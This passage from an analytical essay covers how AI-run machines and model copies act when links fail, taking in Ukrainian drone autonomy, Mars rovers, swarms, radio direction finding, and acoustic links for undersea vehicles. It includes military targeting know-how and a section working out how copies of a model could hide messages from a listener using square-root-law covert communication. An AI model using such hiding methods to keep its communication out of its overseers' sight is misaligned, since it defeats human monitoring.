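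Russian command posts in February are a closer match, because people at both ends could make decisions. They kept voice and text but lost live video. Copies in their place could have exchanged more text over the remaining links, but they would also have lost the video, so the Russian experience of losing it probably applies to them.

The war doesn't show whether copies could make up for missing messages by predicting each other, because no two Russian officers shared a policy as copies do. The published figures also count attacks, hits and square kilometres, and don't show whether two units that couldn't talk made decisions that fitted together. Some of what went wrong was peculiarly human. Ukrainian activists posed as a service that could reconnect the terminals, and Russian soldiers sent them the details of more than 2,400, which helped Ukrainian artillery find some of the terminals. A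 spokesman for the activists told Adams that the soldiers no longer trust each other. Copies might still trust each other after such a trick, but if one of them fell for it, the others probably would too.

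## Machines that carry on when the link is lost

A drone that loses contact with its pilot can finish its mission only if something on board makes the decisions the pilot would have made. It is therefore useful to define autonomy by the decisions a machine makes on board, regardless of how far it flies alone. A cruise missile that follows a stored route for 1,000 km makes almost no decisions, because people chose the route and the target before launch. A small drone that picks one truck out of five in its last ten seconds is more autonomous.

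A drone pilot has to hold a course, choose a target, keep the drone aimed at it, change the plan when something goes wrong, and coordinate with other units. Engineers have automated some of these tasks much further than others. Kateryna Bondar's report for the American think tank CSIS, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that AI in Ukraine takes over single functions and typically does not find, select and attack a target by itself. A Ukrainian drone programmer who goes by "Jack" calls this "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

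| Decision made on board | In use at the end of 2026 | Only tested |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a course without satellite navigation | Some Ukrainian drones compare camera images with a stored map | – |
| Tracking a target that a person chose | Many Ukrainian strike drones, some interceptors | Newer modules for hitting moving vehicles |
| Choosing the target | Narrow cases, such as weapons that home in on radars | Ranking several targets, recognising people |
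| Replanning the mission | The daily schedule of a Mars rover | – |
| Cooperating with other machines | Small groups of drones in Ukraine | Larger swarms, groups of jets |

### Navigation and target lock

Jamming often blocks satellite navigation as well as the pilot's link. A drone can then estimate its position from its last known position and its own measurements of speed and direction, but the errors add up. If its heading is wrong by one degree, it will be 3.5 km off course after 200 km. Software can correct the estimate by comparing the camera's view of the ground with a stored map. In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, confirms that some systems already navigate this way. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, Irina Terekh, the head of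 the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, describes using the same method to make the final correction to a drone's course. A radio jammer can't interfere with the comparison, but fog, fresh snow or an outdated map can.

Many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock, or terminal guidance, for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a target in the video, and software then follows it from one image to the next and steers towards it, even if the video and control links fail. Zhluktenko calls this quite useful because pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact. Even without jamming, the Hornet, a strike drone that communicates through Starlink, can lose its satellites when it turns sharply or dives steeply, as drones do when they attack. Ukraine also credits AI with guiding some drones to their targets after they lost contact during Operation Spiderweb, its raid on Russian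 air bases in June 2025.

Interceptor drones use similar software to attack other drones. In *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*, a Spanish version of a 2026 New York Times article, Varenikova describes watching the Ukrainian company SkyFall demonstrate one against a replica of a Russian Shahed, a long-range attack drone. The software spotted the decoy long before the pilot could and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer, told the software to follow the decoy, let go of the controls and pressed a button to order the final attack. SkyFall said its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November 2025, out of thousands of interceptions, so most still relied on a pilot's steering.

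Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that another company had automated 95% of the interception process. That figure is the share of the work the software does, not how often the interceptor hits. A person still has to choose the target and authorise the attack. SkyFall was also testing interceptors that launch by themselves when radar detects a raid.

### Forecasts and measured hit rates

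Writers most often quote a hit rate of 80% for AI-guided drones, a figure that goes back to the unnamed Ukrainian official's 2024 prediction. Bondar's report gives a similar number for drones already in use. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, she reported that success rises from 10–20% to around 70–80% when drones steer themselves over the final 100 to 1,000 metres.

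The size of the improvement depends on a crew's starting hit rate, so no single multiplier applies to the whole army. Bondar's starting range is close to the official's figure for new pilots, and most units were already doing better than that. An experienced crew that goes from 40% to 80% doubles its hits, while a new pilot who goes from 10% to 80% gets eight times as many. This difference makes sense if the software mainly replaces skill in the last seconds.

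*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a 2026 trial in which seven companies tested their guidance modules. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Teams needed two hits in up to three attempts to pass, and six of the seven did.

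This is better evidence than the forecast, but it leaves the hit rate uncertain. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a team passes with probability

3p² − 2p³

The result, six of seven companies passing, fits a hit rate near 80% best, though seven companies are too few to rule out 60% or 90%. A company whose drones hit 60% of the time would pass in about 65% of trials, and one whose drones hit 80% of the time in about 90%. If all seven companies were equally good, exactly six would pass about 38% of the time at a hit rate of 80%, 18% at 60% and 17% at 90%. The trial also covered only one kind of target, and the ministry's description doesn't mention jamming or anyone shooting back.

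The ministry also reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of 2026, without saying how many there were. Unless the total number of successful strikes grew a lot, AI-guided strikes can't have made up more than a tenth of them in January, since ten times that share would be all of them. In March 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted at least half the drones it bought that year to have AI guidance, up from 0.5%. AI-guided drones' share of purchases may differ from their share of hits, but Ukraine probably fell well short of that aim.

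### Who chooses the target

A few weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives at it. Picking out a radar is much easier than choosing among vehicles or people, because a radar transmits and few civilian objects resemble it.

*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that in a Swedish test in January 2026, a drone ranked the possible targets it found and struck one. But people had mapped the area where it could attack, the link stayed on, and a pilot stood by to take over. The test therefore didn't show how the software would choose targets if the link were lost.

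Ukrainian developers and officials give several reasons for keeping operators. The ministry cites ethics, and Terekh believes a human should make the final decision. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand a situation as an operator does. Another expert told UNN that a system error could turn a drone flying 200 km by itself into a threat to friendly troops or civilians, so he would have an operator guide it to the target area before it searches alone.

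Varenikova writes that the requirement for human approval is now more an ethical limit than a technical one, although telling friendly from enemy fighters remains a great challenge. That challenge weakens the claim, because a system that can't reliably tell whose soldiers it has found needs human approval for a technical reason, regardless of its makers' ethical views.

Better cameras would solve only part of this problem. A drone flying at 150 km/h takes 80 minutes to cover 200 km, and in that time friendly troops may have entered a village that the enemy held at launch. Soldiers and vehicles on both sides can look much the same, so the drone may need a report of the change more than a sharper picture. The operator may have heard about it from another unit, and over a working link can take it into account before approving a strike. Onboard software can take over the steering, and perhaps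 some of the judgement, but without the link it can't get information that reached the operator after launch.

### Rovers on Mars

Mars is so far away that signals take too long for a driver on Earth to steer even a slow rover in real time. On its longest one-day drive, in June 2025, NASA's Perseverance, which landed in 2021, covered 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). At that pace, it travels 34 metres in the 22 minutes a signal takes to reach Earth when Mars is farthest away, and another 34 before a reply arrives. A warning about a rock could therefore reach the rover after it had hit the rock.

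Perseverance's navigation software works in short cycles. It builds a height map of the ground ahead from pairs of images, ranks possible paths towards the next goal by how promising they look, checks whether the rover would clear the ground along each one, and picks the best safe path. A second computer processes the images while the rover is moving, whereas earlier rovers had to stop before each stretch. By 11 October 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.22 km, farther than any other vehicle on another world. It had covered more than 90% of that distance by autonomous navigation, compared with around 5% for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity (Farkas, *NASA's Perseverance Just Broke The Off-World Driving Record, While Mostly Steering Itself*, 2026) and 6.2% for Curiosity (IEEE Spectrum, *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars*, 2026).

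These percentages measure how much of the distance the rover found its own path between waypoints, which people normally set. In December 2025, engineers let an AI model set them instead. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how Claude, a model made by Anthropic, used images and slope data from orbit to plan routes for two drives of 210 and 246 metres. The model ran on Earth, and engineers checked its commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them. Using the model saved planners' time but didn't make the rover any more independent.

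On 5 October 2023, the Perseverance mission began using On Board Planner, which changes the rover's schedule on the spot. Before that, the team on Earth fixed the time of each activity in advance. The planner accounts for how long activities really last and for conditions on Mars, which has significantly reduced the rover's idle time (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%.

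Mars is an easy place for a rover to replan alone. It can usually stop and wait if something looks wrong, nothing there is trying to deceive it, and no one else's safety depends on its timetable, since Curiosity is in a different crater. On Earth, replanning can cause trouble for a partner. If A changes its plan at 9.40 and can't tell B, A may do its own job better while B still relies on the old plan.

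### Swarms and lost contact

Target lock lets a drone finish its attack after it loses the link to its pilot, but it does not let drones cooperate. If two pilots mark the same truck and then both lose the link, both drones will fly at that truck and the truck behind it will drive on. With a working link, the pilots could have agreed to attack one truck each.

Swarm software lets machines divide the work themselves. In October 2016, three American fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California. Volny's *Sestřelit jeden nestačí. Roje dronů ukazují děsivou podobu války budoucnosti* reports that the group had no leader, made decisions jointly by communicating, and adapted as drones joined or left. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that one unit in Ukraine had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 combat operations, usually with three drones. People picked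 the target, and the drones decided among themselves when each would attack.

Most of the larger projects of 2026 were still trials. The British army spent eight weeks experimenting with a swarm of eight aircraft from Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, which describes the system as a test bed. On 26 October, several of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to accompany fighters, flew in formation for the first time and practised attacks on distant aircraft. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* notes that the software company Shield AI did not say how many took part. Boero's *Bluffant, Airbus a fait voler des drones autonomes capables de "penser"* (2026) reports that Airbus showed drones that share a single artificial intelligence in real time. This design is close to Patel's picture of copies that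 exchange everything, and it depends just as much on the link.

A swarm that survives losing a drone may not survive losing contact with one. When a drone is shot down, the others can safely take over its task. A jammed drone also goes silent, but it may still be carrying out its task, so reassigning the task could leave two drones doing the same job. Not reassigning it leaves it undone if the drone was destroyed. Removing drones from a connected swarm is therefore an easier test than cutting the links between them.

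In 2018, in a programme called CODE, the US military research agency DARPA tested groups of drones in flight with their communications degraded or denied. The drones kept pursuing their mission objectives without live human direction because they had those objectives on board from the start.

Lockheed Martin's claim about a September 2026 trial of its CARI system comes closer to a real counterexample. CARI sends up a swarm of defensive drones that forms a barrier against an attacking swarm and changes shape as the attackers change course. According to Mediafax's *Noul război*, Lockheed Martin says the formation kept working when some of the drones temporarily lost their connection. A fixed plan would not have been enough, since the attackers were moving.

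But the formation could have kept working in two ways. The disconnected drones might have seen the attackers with their own sensors and moved to the right places, which would be cooperation without messages. Or the drones that were still connected might have closed the gaps, as they would if the others had crashed. The account doesn't make clear which happened, and it comes from the company that wants to sell the system. To find out, testers would have to cut every link between the drones at once, after the attackers had started doing something the plan did not cover. They would then have to compare the result with the same swarm fully connected.

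## Staying silent to avoid detection

Jamming cuts a swarm's links, but operators also shut down working links themselves, because an enemy can detect and locate a transmitter by its signal. Militaries limit their radio, radar and other transmissions for the same reason, a practice called emission control.

If an enemy is jamming the link, A can't warn B about the bridge, however urgent the news. If A is silent by choice, it can still send the warning, but it has to judge whether doing so is worth the risk of being detected. When B hears nothing, it can't tell whether A is jammed, destroyed, silent on purpose or without news.

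### What a transmission gives away

Encryption hides a message's content but not its existence. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) point out in *Hiding Information in Noise* that encrypted traffic can itself arouse suspicion. A listener who can't read a message can still note where it came from, how long it was, how often the sender transmits and who answers. A site that exchanges messages with ten others is probably a headquarters, and a sudden rise in its traffic may mean an attack is coming. In the 1920s, the United States followed Japanese naval exercises by monitoring the ships' radios, even in fog.

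A listener finds the direction of a transmitter by comparing its signal at two or more antennas. If the antennas are a distance d apart and the wave arrives at an angle θ from straight ahead, it reaches the second antenna later by

Δt = d sin θ / c

If a radio signal arrives 30 degrees from straight ahead at two antennas one metre apart, it reaches one antenna 1.7 billionths of a second before the other. The receiver measures this delay as a shift between the two waves, which gives a line on the map. The transmitter is where this line crosses one from a listener somewhere else. An error of one degree moves a line by about 500 metres at a distance of 30 km, so listeners take many bearings or move closer. Listeners with closely matched clocks can also compare arrival times. If a signal reaches one listener a microsecond before another, the transmitter is 300 metres closer to the first.

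Raising a receiver extends its range because the Earth's curvature blocks most radio signals. In Hindustan Times' *Drones don't just blow up the enemy*, Withington, the electronic-warfare analyst, says that a lorry with a ten-metre antenna can detect transmitters about 13 km away, and the same receiver on a drone at 1,000 metres can detect them 130 km away. The German manufacturer Aaronia claims that three drones carrying its equipment can locate a transmitter to within 25 metres from up to 75 km away. At that distance, 25 metres is an angle of 0.02 degrees, so such accuracy probably requires very good conditions.

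Short messages used to be a good defence against direction finding, because operators of early direction finders turned the antenna by hand and could need a minute or more to take a bearing. In the Second World War, the Allies used sets that took bearings much faster by comparing several fixed antennas at once. German submarines already shortened their reports with a codebook of brief codes for standard items such as a convoy's position or the weather. The German navy then developed Kurier, a system that cut a typical transmission from 20 seconds to about a quarter of a second, but the war ended before it became effective.

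### Command posts and drone crews in Ukraine

*Ha kész a torta, szólunk a drónosoknak, hogy öljétek meg őket* (Győri, 2026) describes a visit to the radio intelligence unit of a Ukrainian air assault brigade. An analyst, H., collects signals and other digital traces left by Russian soldiers and layers them on a map. When the layers point to a position, H. passes it to drone crews, who attack it. Russia used similar methods in eastern Ukraine before 2022, detecting Ukrainian radios and then targeting them with rockets, according to the Hudson Institute's *The Fall and Rise of Russian Electronic Warfare*.

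The number of units lost this way is harder to establish. The Cove's *Graveyard of C2 nodes* (2024), from an Australian Army website, counts 22 successful attacks on Russian headquarters around Chornobaivka in eight months. Radio signals may not have exposed all of them, since camera drones and local informers also find targets. In OBOZ.UA's *Операция "Дроноцид"*, a Ukrainian intelligence officer says that his service found about 90 positions of Russian drone crews in the summer of 2025, and that Ukrainian forces destroyed or damaged 42 targets. The remaining crews had to keep moving, and their flights fell from 15–20 a day to about seven. The officer also says that his service knew the crews by name, which it could not have learned just by locating their transmitters.

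Changes in how armies behave are better evidence that radio matters, because armies rarely give up useful equipment without a reason. The U.S. Army's *Lessons Learned from the Ukrainian Territorial Defense Forces* recommends basements for command posts, partly because they mask radio emissions. The magazine Armada International reports wartime advice not to use long-range shortwave radio at command posts, since its signals are strong and easy to recognise. Karoki's *Targeted and Exposed* lists emission control and smaller, more mobile command posts among the war's lessons for American aviation units.

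Some units hide by making their emissions resemble those around them. DefenseScoop describes an exercise in which an American division commander's vehicles switched between networks to match whichever emissions were most common nearby. The commander's vehicle could also run about 400 metres of fibre-optic cable into a building. If the antenna stays with the vehicle, a missile that homes in on it and lands within 25 metres will miss the people in the building.

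### How much a sender can hide

A unit that must transmit can make its signal so weak that a listener can't distinguish it from noise. Engineers call this communication with a low probability of detection. Spreading a signal over a wide band, which helps against jamming, also helps here. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) gave the idea an exact meaning in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. A listener can raise a false alarm when nobody is transmitting, with probability α, or miss a real transmission, with probability β. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin has α + β = 1. A transmission counts as hidden if

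α + β ≥ 1 − ε

for a small ε, so that even the best detector does hardly better than the coin.

Bash and colleagues proved that a sender can hide only about √n bits in n uses of a noisy channel, so transmitting for four times as long hides only twice as many bits. A channel use is one chance to set the signal to a new value, and a 20 MHz band offers about 40 million of them a second. The total energy of the noise grows in proportion to n, but its random variation grows only in proportion to √n. The sender's total energy has to stay within that variation, or a simple power detector will detect the transmission. The power per use can therefore be at most proportional to 1/√n. At such low power, the number of bits that get through per use is proportional to the power, so n uses carry about n × 1/√n = √n bits.

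Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, derived the constant:

hidden bits ≈ (N_L / N_B) × √(δn) / ln 2

N_L is the noise at the listener relative to the strength of A's signal there, and N_B is the same ratio at B. δ limits how far the listener's readings may depart from pure noise, and δ = 0.02 keeps α + β at 0.9 or more. The table applies the formula to the 20 MHz link, for a listener that receives A's signal as clearly as B does.

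| Time on the air | Bits A can hide | Tokens, at 17 bits each | Average bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,300 | 76 | 1,300 |
| 1 minute | 10,000 | 590 | 170 |
| 1 hour | 77,000 | 4,600 | 22 |
| 1 day | 380,000 | 22,000 | 4 |

A could send a 20-token warning about the bridge undetected in less than a tenth of a second, but it would need 19 hours to send the 20,000 tokens it has taken in since six o'clock undetected. If a listener were ten times closer to A than the relay drone is, it would receive the signal 100 times more strongly, and A would need almost 12 minutes to send the warning undetected. B would still get it before the convoy leaves at ten.

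Copies can use their shared model to compress the message to just over a sixth of its length. The time needed to hide a message grows with the square of its length, so compression cuts the time by a factor of 32, from 12 minutes to about 22 seconds. Real systems would do worse, because the formula describes long transmissions with ideal codes and B has to pick the signal out of much stronger noise.

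A and B also need to share a secret that the listener doesn't have, and in Bash and colleagues' scheme this secret is longer than the message. For a 12-minute transmission it would be several million bits, which A and B could easily store before they separate. They can't reuse it, and openly negotiating a new one on a channel the enemy monitors would reveal that they mean to communicate.

### When the law is looser

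The square-root law assumes that the listener knows the noise level, knows when a message might come and expects no other signals. *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014) considers a sender who secretly picks one of T time slots, so the listener has to watch them all. The more slots there are, the more likely it is that some containing only noise will look loud by chance, so the listener must set a higher threshold for raising the alarm. The sender can then hide about √(n log T) bits. With 86,400 one-second slots in a day, this is roughly three times what the square-root law allows, leaving constants aside.

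If the noise at the listener varies unpredictably, the listener has no steady baseline for comparison, and the sender may be able to hide a constant number of bits per second for as long as it likes. Friendly jammers can create this uncertainty on purpose, if they transmit whether or not there is a message to hide. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) adds the case of a sender who knows the current state of the channel. However, *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) argues that earlier work was too optimistic because it judged secrecy by the listener's worst case. Ahmadi and colleagues show that a listener can subtract any interference it can predict, so only the part it fails to remove hides the message. An enemy's own jamming may therefore do little to hide A from that enemy's listeners.

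A can also send a constant stream of encrypted filler and include real messages in it. This hides when A is sending them, but not where A is.

### Listening without answering

Receiving messages reveals almost nothing, so a silent copy can still be well informed. Submarines have long listened to broadcasts from shore this way. But a silent copy can't report what it sees or confirm that a message arrived.

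Suppose only A may transmit, because A is far behind the front and B is close to it. A sends its reports and its plan, so B's context comes to include most of what A knows, while A learns nothing about B. B can therefore predict A much better than A can predict B, so B should adapt and A should stick to any plan it has announced. When A reports that a bridge is down, B can't reply to confirm that it received the warning. If each attempt gets through 70% of the time, sending the warning three times raises the chance to 97%, but gives listeners three chances to find A. A may still learn that the warning arrived if its scouts see the trucks take another road.

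Suppose only B may transmit. B announces that the convoy will cross the bridge at ten. A knows this is a mistake and can't say so, but it can still send troops to stop the trucks. The obvious remedy is to let A transmit in emergencies. Navies kept radio silence but let ships break it for urgent reports, such as contact with the enemy, so a scout's silence was also evidence that it hadn't found the enemy.

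How much B can learn from silence depends on why A might be silent. If B thinks there is a 10% chance that the bridge is down, and A would get a warning through nine times out of ten, then hearing nothing should lower B's estimate to about 1%. If jamming would stop half of A's warnings, the estimate should fall only to about 5%. Human units reason like this too, but officers differ about what justifies breaking silence. B has the same policy as A, so it can consider what it would have reported in A's place.

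### When a message is worth the risk

A should transmit when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

p_arrive × p_new × gain > p_found × p_hit × loss

Here p_arrive is the chance that the message arrives, p_new the chance that B doesn't already know its content, p_found the chance that the enemy locates A, and p_hit the chance that it then strikes A before A can move away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bridge warning would save all ten trucks in the convoy. If p_arrive is 0.9 and p_new is 0.8, the expected gain is 7.2 trucks. If p_found is 0.3, p_hit is 0.5 and losing A's vehicle is as bad as losing 20 trucks, the expected loss is equivalent to 3 trucks, so A should send the warning. A report that the bridge is still standing would carry the same risk and gain almost nothing, since B would cross anyway.

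The risk also depends on what A has sent before and what it will need to send later. If A sends a faint message every minute, a patient listener can add up the evidence. *LPD Communication* (2019) shows that a listener will eventually detect any sender that keeps transmitting at a fixed power. It also considers a listener who jams the channel after every alarm. An unimportant message at 9.30 could then trigger jamming that blocks the warning at 9.40. But if an enemy drone is already circling over A's vehicle, another transmission reveals little, and A might as well send everything it has.

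If the enemy destroys A, the weights survive in B, and the only losses are the vehicle, any people aboard and any information A had not yet passed on. In that respect, losing A is less serious than losing a human commander. But if the enemy captures A's computer intact, it may obtain the weights and could use them to study how B and every other copy are likely to act.

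## Undersea vehicles and the limits of acoustic links

Underwater communication combines long delays, low data rates and the risk of detection. Suppose A and B now run in two submerged vehicles 10 km apart, and A has just found mines in a channel that B is due to enter. A can't use ordinary radio to warn B.

### Why radio fails in salt water

Salt water conducts electricity, so a radio wave drives currents in it, and those currents turn the wave's energy into heat. In typical seawater, the wave's amplitude falls to 37% of its value over a distance of about

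δ = 250 / √f metres

where f is the frequency in hertz. At 50 million hertz, in the middle of the band that SINCGARS radios use, δ is 3.5 cm. After 35 cm, only two billionths of the power remains.

Lower frequencies reach deeper. At 20,000 hertz, δ is 1.8 metres, and navies use frequencies near this to reach submarines 10 to 40 metres down. From 1989 to 2004, the US Navy also broadcast at 76 hertz from antenna lines tens of kilometres long, reaching submarines hundreds of metres deep. A vehicle can receive such signals on a trailing wire, but it can't carry a transmitter able to reply.

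Submerged vehicles mostly communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, 200,000 times slower than light. A warning from one copy to another takes 6.7 seconds to cover 10 km. On land, a signal's travel time is small compared with the time a language model takes to write the message, but at sea it soon becomes the larger part of the delay. If a copy takes three seconds to write 300 tokens, the message spends longer travelling than being written once the receiver is more than 4.5 km away.

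This delay hardly matters for a single warning, because B moves at perhaps two metres per second and advances only 13 metres while the message is on its way. It matters much more when messages go back and forth. If A's modem sends a 64-byte packet and waits for B to confirm it before sending another, each packet takes about 13.6 seconds, so a link that could carry 2,000 bits per second delivers only 38. As with a satellite link, it is better for A to send all the packets without waiting, with enough repetition that B can do without some of them.

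### Range against data rate

Water absorbs high-pitched sound much more strongly than low-pitched sound. Lucani, Médard and Stojanovic (2009), in *Capacity Scaling Laws for Underwater Networks*, put the absorption coefficient at 100,000 hertz about a thousand times higher than at a few hertz. According to *Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2008), the power lost over a distance l at frequency f is

A(l, f) = (l / l_ref)^k × a(f)^l

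where l_ref is a reference distance, k lies between 1 and 2 depending on how the sound spreads, and a(f) is the absorption per kilometre. Because l is an exponent in the last factor, absorption dominates over long distances. By Thorp's formula, a standard fit to measurements, absorption over 10 km takes about 15% of the power at 1,000 hertz and 94% at 10,000 hertz. At 100,000 hertz nothing measurable is left.

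A long link must therefore use low frequencies, which leave little room for a wide band. Ships and turbulence make the lowest frequencies noisy, and waves add noise higher up. As distance grows, the usable band narrows and moves to lower frequencies. *On the Relationship between Transmission Power and Capacity* (Lucani, Stojanovic and Médard, 2008) gives approximate formulas for the band's width and edge.

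Echoes also interfere with the signal. If two vehicles are 1 km apart and 50 metres deep, sound that bounces off the surface travels 5 metres farther than sound on the direct path and arrives 3.3 milliseconds later. At 5,000 symbols a second, the echo of each symbol would overlap with the symbol sent about 17 places later. The surface moves, so the echoes keep changing. Sound also bends towards layers where it travels more slowly, which leaves shadow zones that it barely reaches.

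| Link | Reach | Bits per second | 20,000 tokens | One large camera image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser light | Tens of metres | 1 billion | 0.3 ms | 2.5 ms |
| Sound, moderate range | About 1 km | 20,000 | 17 s | 2 min |
| Sound, long range | About 10 km | 2,000 | 3 min | 21 min |
| Sound, poor conditions | Several km | 100 | 57 min | 7 hours |
| Very-low-frequency radio, receiving only | Thousands of km | 300 | 19 min | 2.3 hours |

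The distances are approximate. *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026) puts sound links at tens of thousands of bits per second at moderate ranges and a few thousand at long ranges, and cites a laser experiment that reached 10 billion bits per second over 28 to 38 metres. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives lower rates for sound, from 100 to a few thousand bits per second over several kilometres.

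Any of these sound links could carry A's warning about the mines, but they might not be able to carry the sonar picture behind it, so B might have to rely on A's description. An enemy can also hear a modem from any direction, and the narrow band makes the signal harder to hide. With a 5,000-hertz channel, A could hide only about 20 bits in the first second, compared with 1,300 on the radio link in the last section.

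### Light, surfacing, buoys and docks

Two vehicles that need to exchange more data than an acoustic link can carry can meet and use light. An enemy would have to be very close to intercept the beam, but the vehicles have to leave their tasks and find each other. The trip is worthwhile for large amounts of data. The 140 gigabytes of weight changes from a model with 70 billion weights would take almost 18 years to send at 2,000 bits per second. A vehicle could carry them 10 km in about 83 minutes and transfer them by laser in another 19 minutes. Cosimo, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, describe earlier work on vehicles that ferry data between separated groups in this way.

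Surfacing gives a vehicle radio and satellite links but exposes it to radar, cameras and direction finders. A surfaced vehicle can also be captured. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship seized an American research glider in the South China Sea while the American ship that had deployed it was nearby. China returned the glider five days later.

A vehicle can stay deep while a buoy transmits for it. Submarines can release buoys that wait before sending their message. If the wait is two hours, a vehicle moving at two metres per second is 14 km away by then, but the message is two hours old. Docking stations on the seabed can recharge a vehicle, collect its data and load new instructions over a cable. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* found no commercial docking station in 2024. A dock also stays in one place, so an enemy who finds it can watch it or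 cut its cable.

### Vehicles that carry their orders with them

Research gliders have worked with infrequent contact for more than two decades. A glider changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn part of that motion into forward travel at about 1 km/h. Every few hours it surfaces, fixes its position by satellite, sends a summary of its measurements and collects any new waypoints. If there are none, it continues with the old ones. In October 2025, Rutgers University and the company Teledyne Marine launched a glider called Redwing to attempt to circle the globe.

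Smaller fleets use similar rules. Durrant, Meyers and colleagues (2025) added an acoustic modem and a sonar that measures speed to a basic vehicle that costs under $3,000, and tested the result in lakes in Utah (*Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research*). The crew loads the waypoints before launch, and the only command an operator can send by sound during a mission is to abort. The vehicles are slightly buoyant, so one that loses power or control floats to the surface.

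The largest military undersea vehicles have to make more decisions alone. Software controls the navigation and mission decisions of Australia's Ghost Shark, an electric vehicle made by the American defence company Anduril, according to Il Giornale's *Scende in campo il "Ghost shark"*. Libertad Digital's *Australia arma sus drones submarinos Ghost Shark* (2026) reports that Australia signed a contract worth 1.7 billion Australian dollars for several dozen in September 2025. The navy received the first in January 2026, and Ghost Sharks took part in exercises off California that October, according to N1's *Otkrivene tri dosad čuvane tajne*. Boeing delivered the US Navy's first Orca, a large undersea test vehicle, in December 2023, about three years late.

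In October 2026, Australia revealed that each Ghost Shark could carry up to 12 sea mines, supplies for special forces, or small flying drones with explosives. Defense Daily's *Australia Unveils New Anduril Ghost Shark UUV Payloads* also reports that some of these payloads will be tested under AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States.

A person can choose where to lay mines before the vehicle leaves port. It is harder to decide what the vehicle should do if it receives no messages for ten days. If it is ordered to lay the mines unless it receives a cancellation, one lost message could mean mining a harbour after a ceasefire. An enemy can stop the operation by blocking the broadcast if the vehicle must wait for confirmation. Better onboard software doesn't remove this choice, because it can't detect a ceasefire from the seabed. The flying drones allow more human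 control because they could in principle use radio once in the air.

### What cooperating vehicles send each other

In the Utah trials, a lead vehicle asked two followers in turn for their status. Each answered with 28 bytes containing its estimated position and orientation, its depth, and a code whose bits stood for different conditions. That is as much data as 13 tokens of text. The modems could carry one 30-byte packet every four seconds, and if no answer came in that time, the leader moved on to the next vehicle. At that rate, each of two followers reports every eight seconds, and each of 20 would report every 80 seconds.

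*Boundary Control Behaviors of Multiple Low-cost AUVs Using Acoustic Communication* (Tarnini, Iacoponi and colleagues, 2024) describes vehicles that used even less information. They stayed inside a boundary around a beacon using little more than their measured distance from it and their compass heading. In simulations with a circular boundary 30 metres in radius, the largest overshoot was about 1.5 metres with one or two vehicles. It rose to 1.9 metres with three because the beacon measured the distances one vehicle at a time. The method also worked in the ocean.

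Vehicles can avoid the queue if their clocks are synchronized. As *Synchronous-Clock Range-Angle Relative Acoustic Navigation* (2021) explains, a vehicle that knows exactly when a beacon transmitted can calculate its distance from the arrival time without replying, so one broadcast serves any number of vehicles. A clock error of one millisecond shifts the calculated distance by 1.5 metres.

In November 2025, off La Spezia in Italy, Cosimo and colleagues had one submerged vehicle send another 100 packets of 64 bytes, about one every five seconds, at each of four distances. Of each 100 packets, 98 arrived at 120 metres, 78 at 265 metres, 9 at 960 metres and 15 at 1,030 metres. At the two longest distances, the receiver got about 30 tokens' worth of data every 34 to 57 seconds on average. At 960 metres, a packet took about 1.5 seconds to arrive, including 0.64 seconds for the sound to travel.

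The leading vehicle then looked for the depth where sound travelled slowest, which should carry signals farthest, and told the other to move there. It repeated the order every five seconds while descending, in case the other vehicle was in a shadow zone, and the other ignored the repeats. After both had moved, 17 and 15 packets in 100 arrived at the two long distances, gains of two and six that could easily be chance. At the two short distances, reception fell from 98 to 59 and from 78 to 35. The paper calls these drops negligible, which is inconsistent with its own numbers. The new depth may not have caused them, because the vehicles had drifted and turned between the tests, and the modems worked best when the vehicles were stern to stern.

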